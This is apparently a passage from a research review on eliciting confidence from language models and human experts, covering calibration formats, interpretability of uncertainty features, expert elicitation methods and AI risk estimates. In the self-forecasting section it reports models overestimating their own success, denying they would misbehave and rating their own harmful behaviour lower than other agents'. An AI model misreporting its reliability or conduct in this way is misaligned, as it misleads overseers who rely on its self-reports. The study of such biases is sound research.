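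The model expressed its certainty in three formats. In the first, it completed a sentence, where "might be" counted as uncertain and "is" as certain. In the second, it answered the question but could reply "I don't know". In the third, it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, where only 5 counted as certain. In the 300 stories without a definite answer, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when completing sentences, 27% when it could reply "I don't know" and 80% when rating its confidence. The 14% excludes 61 replies that only listed the possible places or repeated the clues.

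The score may exaggerate the difference. The prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", but the model had not given an answer. A 5 could mean that the model was sure the clues did not determine the answer. Asking for the probability that the pencil is in the blue box would remove this ambiguity.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They used a tool that breaks down the model's internal activity into features, patterns that researchers can strengthen or weaken separately. Certainty appeared to be the default, supported by many features that were active in both kinds of story. Uncertainty depended on a small set of dedicated features. Switching off 20 of these uncertainty features made the model stop writing "might" in stories where it had correctly used the word. Switching off the 20 features most associated with certainty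 had no effect.

They also made the uncertainty features three times as strong in cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty:

| Format | Errors before | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 34 | 32 |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The researchers found the features using sentences with "might" and "could", so the features' effect on "I don't know" suggests that the two formats share part of a mechanism. The scores barely moved because the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95%. The test covered only errors, so the table does not show whether the stronger features would also make the model express doubt where it should be confident. The study also used only one small model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

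### Phrases, bins and free numbers

The scale has a milder effect on larger models that reason before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models with about 32 billion parameters to answer trivia questions and rate their confidence. In the main experiment, the models chose from ten labeled bins, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Further tests offered the phrases without the numbers or let the models state any probability.

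The table averages the results for seven of the eight models that used all three scales. It leaves out Qwen3's thinking mode because its published results for the labeled bins are identical to those of another model, QwQ, which suggests a copying error.

| Scale | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, NonambigQA | Right ranked above wrong, TriviaQA | Right ranked above wrong, NonambigQA |
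|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with percentage bins | 10 points | 28 points | 74% | 70% |
| Phrases only | 10 points | 26 points | 75% | 70% |
| Any number | 16 points | 33 points | 77% | 72% |

Yoon and colleagues concluded that models are less well calibrated when they write their own confidence number than when they choose a bin. But the written numbers ranked the answers slightly better on average, perhaps because a finer scale allows fewer ties. Some of the extra calibration error may come from the scoring. Each bin was scored at its midpoint, so a model that chose the top bin was counted as 95% confident, while a model that wrote a number could say 100%. This could account for up to 5 points of error, which is about the average difference between the formats. That is too little to explain why R1-Distill-Qwen's error on TriviaQA rose from 4 to 18 points.

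The text of a model's reasoning also affected its stated confidence. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning raised its calibration error on TriviaQA from 4 to 11 points, but its confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably. Removing the parts where it considered alternatives raised the error to 16 points and made the ranking worse. It seems that the hedging phrases lowered the model's confidence in general, while considering alternatives helped it give lower confidence to wrong answers in particular.

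### One underlying uncertainty, or a new answer each time?

These results may mean that a model has one underlying uncertainty about each answer, which some formats measure badly. An analyst could then look for the format that measures it best or correct the others. But the model may instead construct a new judgment for each format, with no common belief behind them. In that case, the analyst can only find out which format best predicts whether an answer is correct for a particular kind of question.

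The strongest evidence for a common source comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026). They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, using prompts that gave a question and an answer before asking for confidence. They replaced the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer with activity from another question. The model's stated confidence fell when the new activity came from a low-confidence case and rose when it came from a high-confidence case. The same replacement one token later had no such effect.

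A model of this type processes text in order, so its activity at that line break must be the same whether the next line asks for a phrase or a number. Kumaran and colleagues found that this position influenced stated confidence in both formats. If two formats produce different confidence in the same answer after the same earlier text, the difference must arise later, as the model turns the information at the line break into a reply.

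Text before the answer can change the stored information itself, which may be why it matters whether an answer appears in the user's turn. In Mazzaccara and colleagues' experiment, the format instructions came before the story, so they could have affected how the model processed the clues as well as how it replied.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gives the best evidence that a model's confidence depends on how it is read. Five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters expressed their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass. If the three formats reported the same uncertainty, they should have ranked the questions similarly. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.13 for numbers and labels, 0.25 for labels and passing,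 and −0.07 for numbers and passing.

The models' choices to answer or pass were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 2(1 − p), so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. But the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated at least 90% confidence.

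However, 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. When nearly every question gets the same score, the scores cannot rank the questions well, even if the model clearly distinguishes harder questions from easier ones internally. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that numerical confidence failed basic validity tests in all seven chat models it studied, but cautioned that the models might still represent uncertainty internally. The problem may also be worse in small models. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence was more stable across differently worded prompts.

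A model may have more than one kind of internal uncertainty, rather than just one or none. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes Miao and Ungar's finding that information about calibration and information about stated confidence lie in unrelated directions within a model's internal activity. The information that drives a model's stated confidence may therefore differ from the information that best predicts whether it is right.

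#### Tests that could decide

Low correlations between formats mean little without a measure of how consistent each format is with itself. Suppose answers in each format have a correlation of 0.5 with answers to a reworded version of the same request. Under the standard correction for random error,

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(0.5 × 0.5)

so two formats that measured exactly the same thing would still have a correlation of only 0.5. If the observed figure were 0.1, the underlying correlation would be 0.2, which would favor separate answers. An observed figure near 0.5 would favor a common source. The questions would need to vary enough in difficulty to keep most answers away from the top of the scale.

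A researcher could also learn how one format converts to another, for example that "likely" corresponds to 85%, and test the conversion on new questions. If both formats reflect the same uncertainty, the conversion should work for new subjects as well as new questions. Changing the stored information after an answer should also shift the confidence reported in every format by a matching amount. If the change affected phrases but not numbers, even on questions where the numbers had room to change, the formats would have to rely on partly different information.

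The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about a number. A model can be asked for an interval, the probability of a fixed range, or probabilities for a set of bins. If one distribution per question predicted all three answers about as well as the model's answers to reworded requests predicted each other, the model would have something close to a single belief. If each format needed its own distribution, even after correcting for a constant tendency to answer too narrowly or too widely, the answers would depend on how the question was asked, and no general correction could remove that dependence.

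## How should beliefs that bear on AI safety decisions be elicited?

Developers and regulators have to act on estimates of AI risk long before researchers settle whether a respondent has one underlying belief. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on what the phrase should mean.

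AI safety decisions draw on experts' estimates of AI's risks, estimates from language models used in place of experts, and models' forecasts of their own success or behavior.

### What a narrow range can hide

Suppose an expert's 90% interval for the yearly damage from some misuse of AI is $2 million to $20 million. A regulator wants to know the chance that damage will exceed $50 million and assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve.

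1. The natural logarithms of 2 and 20 are 0.693 and 2.996. Their midpoint, 1.844, corresponds to a median of $6.3 million.
2. Half the distance between them is 1.151. Dividing by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 0.700.
3. The logarithm of 50 is 3.912, which is 2.95 standard deviations above the midpoint. The chance of exceeding it is 0.16%.

In many of the experiments on people, though, 90% intervals contained the truth only about half the time. If that is true of this expert, the regulator should divide by 0.674 instead of 1.645. The standard deviation then becomes 1.707, and the chance of exceeding $50 million is 11%.

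| How often such intervals contain the truth | Chance of more than $50 million | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16% | $8 million |
| 80% | 1.1% | $9 million |
| 70% | 3.1% | $12 million |
| 50% | 11% | $27 million |

The error grows with distance from the center of the distribution. Between the top and bottom rows, the chance of exceeding $20 million rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while the chance of exceeding $50 million rises about 70-fold. All these figures assume that the median is right and that the lognormal shape holds far beyond the expert's range, where nobody asked the expert for estimates.

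### Experts estimating the risks of AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers asked cybersecurity experts how these factors would change if attackers had AI at various levels of ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve.

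The experts answered the four-step question, which asks them to rate their own confidence in the range they give. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a 2025 companion paper, explains that this format was chosen to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. The work was demanding, with up to 50 sets of estimates per expert, and only nine of the 43 people invited took part.

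Nobody can yet compare these ranges with outcomes, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently took little account of how far they disagreed with their colleagues, although the group could also have been wrong.

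Combining many factors does not reduce overprecision. If the factors are independent and lognormal, and every range is half as wide as it should be on the logarithmic scale, the range for their product will be too. The choice of curve also affects the reported uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fitted a curve with a fixed maximum, so their model gives any higher value a probability of zero.

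### Models standing in for experts

*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could supply the starting distributions that statisticians usually get from experts. The researchers compared the models' answers about typical effect sizes in psychology with those of six psychologists. The answers differed more between models than between tasks, and telling a model to play an expert in a different subfield made no noticeable difference. The researchers also asked the models for distributions of December weather in 25 cities. In many cases, a simple statistical model needed only two real observations to make better predictions than the language models did.

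Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the thousands of estimates for their nine risk models. Claude answered as five invented experts, such as a specialist in defending networks. On the ransomware questions that human experts had also answered, its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as Claude's did.

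The width of the model's ranges also affected the results. For espionage by top-tier states and ransomware attacks on large companies, its estimates implied that current AI would reduce the expected damage. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, which slightly lowered several factors and so had a large combined effect. They also noticed that the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the original estimates for attacks without AI. As in the table above, removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the central estimate stays the same.

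*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested a similar panel on questions with known answers. Five simulated experts saw how other AI agents had performed on a cybersecurity benchmark, then estimated how often a given agent had succeeded. The average estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically within 4 to 6 percentage points of the truth. But the ranges that panelists called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. This shows that accurate best guesses do not guarantee a usable upper tail, although it is not strictly a failure of calibration, because the prompt asked for plausible ranges rather than 90% intervals.

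Adding more simulated experts does little to fix this. On a set of ransomware questions, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts read a summary of each other's views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread.

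### Models forecasting themselves

A developer may want to know whether an AI agent's work needs checking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 programming tasks and asked another copy of the same model to estimate the chance of success, from 0 to 100%. After reviewing the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but 35% of its attempts had succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 77% and succeeded 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave an average of 61% and succeeded 27% of the time.

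Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced this overconfidence, but GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost as much on successful attempts (about 11 points) as on failures (about 12), so the new prompt made the model more cautious without helping it recognize bad code. Estimates from Claude and Gemini fell more on failures than on successes, although those differences could be due to chance. Statistically correcting the original answers gave much better calibration, but answering 35% every time would have done so too.

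Newer models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that, before starting command-line tasks, every model tested overestimated its chance of completing them, by 13 points (GLM-5.2) to 41 points (Qwen3.5-9B).

It is harder to elicit forecasts of behavior, such as how often a model would give in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine evaluations. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

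| What the model saw | Rate for itself | Rate for AI agents in general | Choice between two situations, for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

When models saw only a description, asking them which situation they would misbehave in more gave better predictions than asking them for a rate. Several models had denied that they would ever misbehave, and a comparison does not allow that answer. The advantage disappeared once the models saw the exact questions, so the comparison seems to have compensated for a poor question rather than revealed deeper self-knowledge.

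Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking a model about itself. It also removed much of a flattering bias, because models' estimates of harmful behavior were about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. One reason to expect poor self-prediction, given in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), is that training gives models little opportunity or incentive to learn how they would act.

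### What professional protocols do

Statisticians have developed formal procedures for eliciting beliefs from experts. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. Alternatively, experts place chips in bins. If an expert has 20 chips, each represents 5% of the probability. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and leads a discussion. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them.

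*Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and found that over half used some version of SHELF. Experts find chips and bins intuitive, but the facilitator's choice of range and bins can influence their answers, which is less of a problem with quartiles. The review did not compare the accuracy of the methods. The experiments on people suggest a trade-off, since ranges based on quartiles tend to be too narrow, while distributions spread over bins capture the truth more often but depend on which bins are used.

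Cooke's method, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, combines experts' separate answers by formula. The experts also answer test questions whose true values only the analyst knows, and their weights depend on those answers:

weight = calibration score × information score

The information score is higher for narrower distributions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert who scores below a cutoff gets no weight.

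With ten test questions, chance has a large effect on these weights. An expert's quartiles should split the true values evenly into four parts. If the parts contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 true values, the standard formula gives a calibration score of 0.94. If two of those values had fallen in the lowest part instead, for a split of 5, 1, 1 and 3, the score would be 0.23 and the expert would get about a quarter as much weight.

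*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared the two procedures with three specialists in motor neuron disease, who answered ten test questions separately and then discussed them as a SHELF group.

| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
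|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

Cooke's method gave the best central estimates, and SHELF gave the best distributions. But the SHELF group had a second look at every question and could see everyone's earlier answers. Three people and ten questions are also far too few to establish a general ranking. An earlier comparison that Williams and colleagues cite found that Cooke's method gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weighting.

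The format of the test questions may have mattered more than the choice of method. Specialists answered four questions with a number of people per 100,000 and the rest with a percentage. One specialist's answers to those four were far from the others', and Cooke's method gave that specialist a weight of zero. Without those four questions, the same specialist would have had the largest weight, 0.45. An analyst who uses Cooke's method should therefore ask the test questions in the same format as the questions that matter.

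### Putting the decision into the question

If a decision depends on whether damage will exceed $50 million, the analyst should ask the expert for the probability that it will. Nobody then has to extend a curve far beyond the range the expert gave, and people are usually better at judging given values than at producing ranges. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that deciding whether an AI model has crossed a risk threshold requires a risk model designed to be clear around that threshold.

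A question that asks for a probability needs to define the event precisely. For an agent partway through a task, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) recommends asking for the probability that the whole task will succeed rather than asking about the next step, because several next steps may be correct.

Asking directly about $50 million in damage may suggest that such damage is plausible, and the answer gives little information about any other threshold that a regulator might adopt later. Asking about several thresholds, some well below $50 million and some well above it, reduces both problems. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on the response scale, as the enormous gap between percentages and "1 in X" odds for human extinction showed. Each scale should therefore be given to some of the respondents.

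The analyst should also ask for a range or a full distribution, calculate the probability of exceeding the threshold from it, and report both results. Suppose a developer will accept at most a 1% chance of exceeding $50 million. If the direct answer is 4% and the range implies 6%, both are above the limit, so the format does not affect the decision. If the range implies 0.2% instead, the decision depends on the format, and reporting only an average would hide this from the people deciding. Agreement between formats is only weak evidence that the answers are right, because both may come from the same mistaken belief.

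A second format also takes more of the experts' time. The surveys of AI researchers could randomly assign hundreds of people to one format or the other, but a panel of nine is too small to split that way. Each expert would have to answer in both formats, preferably on different days so that the first answer influences the second less.

Varying the bins is also hard with a small panel. The American inflation survey needed about 100 people for each set of bins. Members of a small panel can each fill in two sets, which reveals large shifts in their answers but not small ones, or they can give quartiles instead, at the risk of ranges that are too narrow. Testing another set of bins on a language model requires only more queries.

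### Running a model as a respondent

A model that sees its earlier answers may stay consistent with them, so each question format should have a fresh session. However, a model that answers related questions in separate sessions can contradict itself. Lorenz and Fritz treat this as a design choice between coherent and independent answers. When probabilities must fit together, as in a risk model with many parts, the analyst can use a shared session for the final estimates and separate sessions to check them. Using separate sessions with one model still isn't equivalent to consulting separate experts, because the same training shapes all the answers.

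The analyst should fix the wording and the model version before collecting answers, and publish the full prompt. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's studies, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000 among those who pay. The question concerned the amount paid, but four of the five panelists on each model multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The researchers found the mistake by reading the panelists' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

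If analysts settle on a wording without testing it, every later estimate will repeat any error it introduces. They should therefore first try several wordings on questions that will not count toward the results. Publishing the prompts also has a drawback, because later models may learn the questions and expected answers from their training data.

### Testing calibration when outcomes are rare

Resolved questions are the best check on a respondent, and they also let the analyst correct ranges with conformal adjustment. The number of questions needed depends on the size of the error. In the threshold example, suppose the analyst has 20 similar, independent cases with known outcomes, and the expert's ranges imply a 0.16% chance of passing the threshold in each. The probability that at least one case passes is 91% if the true chance is 11%, but only 3% if the expert's ranges are right. Twenty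 cases can therefore expose a very large error, but if the true chance is 1%, the analyst needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass.

For the most serious risks, cases with known answers barely exist. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe a company that wants to estimate the probability that its new security system will fail. The company has no failures to learn from, and if one occurred, it would probably change the system, so the old estimate would no longer apply. The researchers point out that experts' estimates can't be corrected using their past errors when there are few or no past answers to check.

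Analysts can substitute easier questions, such as the success rates of AI agents on benchmarks. But a model's calibration can vary greatly between subjects, so good results on benchmark questions do not guarantee good estimates of catastrophic damage. Morgan and colleagues describe a related difficulty with Cooke's test questions, which must be close enough to the trial to test relevant knowledge without overlapping with the quantities the experts will estimate. Such questions are even harder to find for rare diseases, because less is known about them. When no suitable cases exist, the analyst can still check whether the answers are coherent and report how much they change between formats, though neither shows which answer is right.

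### An experiment on models

Researchers have tested parts of the human findings in language models, but no study described here puts the same numerical questions to a model in all the main formats. An experiment could do so as follows:

1. Choose about 350 numerical questions from several subjects. With that many, a rise in coverage from 60% to 70% would be statistically detectable about 80% of the time, even without using the fact that every format has the same questions.
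2. For each question, give the model the same facts and the same wide outer range, set without reference to the true value. SPIES and MOLE need such a range, and withholding it from the other formats would give those two an unfair hint.
3. In fresh sessions, ask for 5% and 95% quantiles (interval production), probabilities for given ranges (interval evaluation), probabilities for bins (SPIES) and a series of comparisons (MOLE). The given ranges should include ones that the model produced in other sessions.
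4. Convert each set of answers into a 90% interval. ADINA does this for evaluation, and a triangular distribution can do it for MOLE.
5. Repeat every format with different wording, to measure how much the answers vary when the format stays the same.

The researchers would judge the resulting intervals by coverage and interval score. To measure coherence, they could calculate the probability of each interval implied by the model's other answers and see how far it is from 90%.

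Three confounds could produce false differences between formats. A model may have memorized the answers, so the true values should come from unpublished data or from events after its training. It may also reason for longer in some formats, so researchers should set the same reasoning limit for each format, record how much reasoning the model does, and repeat the test with reasoning turned off. Finally, MOLE takes ten comparisons, while a range takes one query. A fair test would also ask for the range ten times and use the median of each end, because taking the lowest and highest ends of the ten ranges would widen the result.

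The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One stable belief | The formats agree with each other about as well as two wordings of one format do |
| A few recalled cases | Produced ranges are too narrow at 50% as well as 90%, and the model judges the same ranges better in a fresh session |
| A preference for informative answers | Explaining the interval score widens produced ranges but hardly changes the probabilities for given ranges |
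| A perception tunnel | Coverage of produced ranges is the same fraction of every requested level |
| Partition dependence | Dividing a bin raises the total probability for the values it covers |
| A pull from the outer range | MOLE's best guesses move when the outer range moves |

More than one of these could be true. The experiment would also need a simple benchmark, which could be the produced ranges widened by a single factor that the researchers choose using other questions. If SPIES or MOLE has higher coverage than the produced ranges but does not have a better interval score than the widened ones, the format has only added width, and an analyst could get the same benefit by asking for a range once and multiplying its width by that factor.
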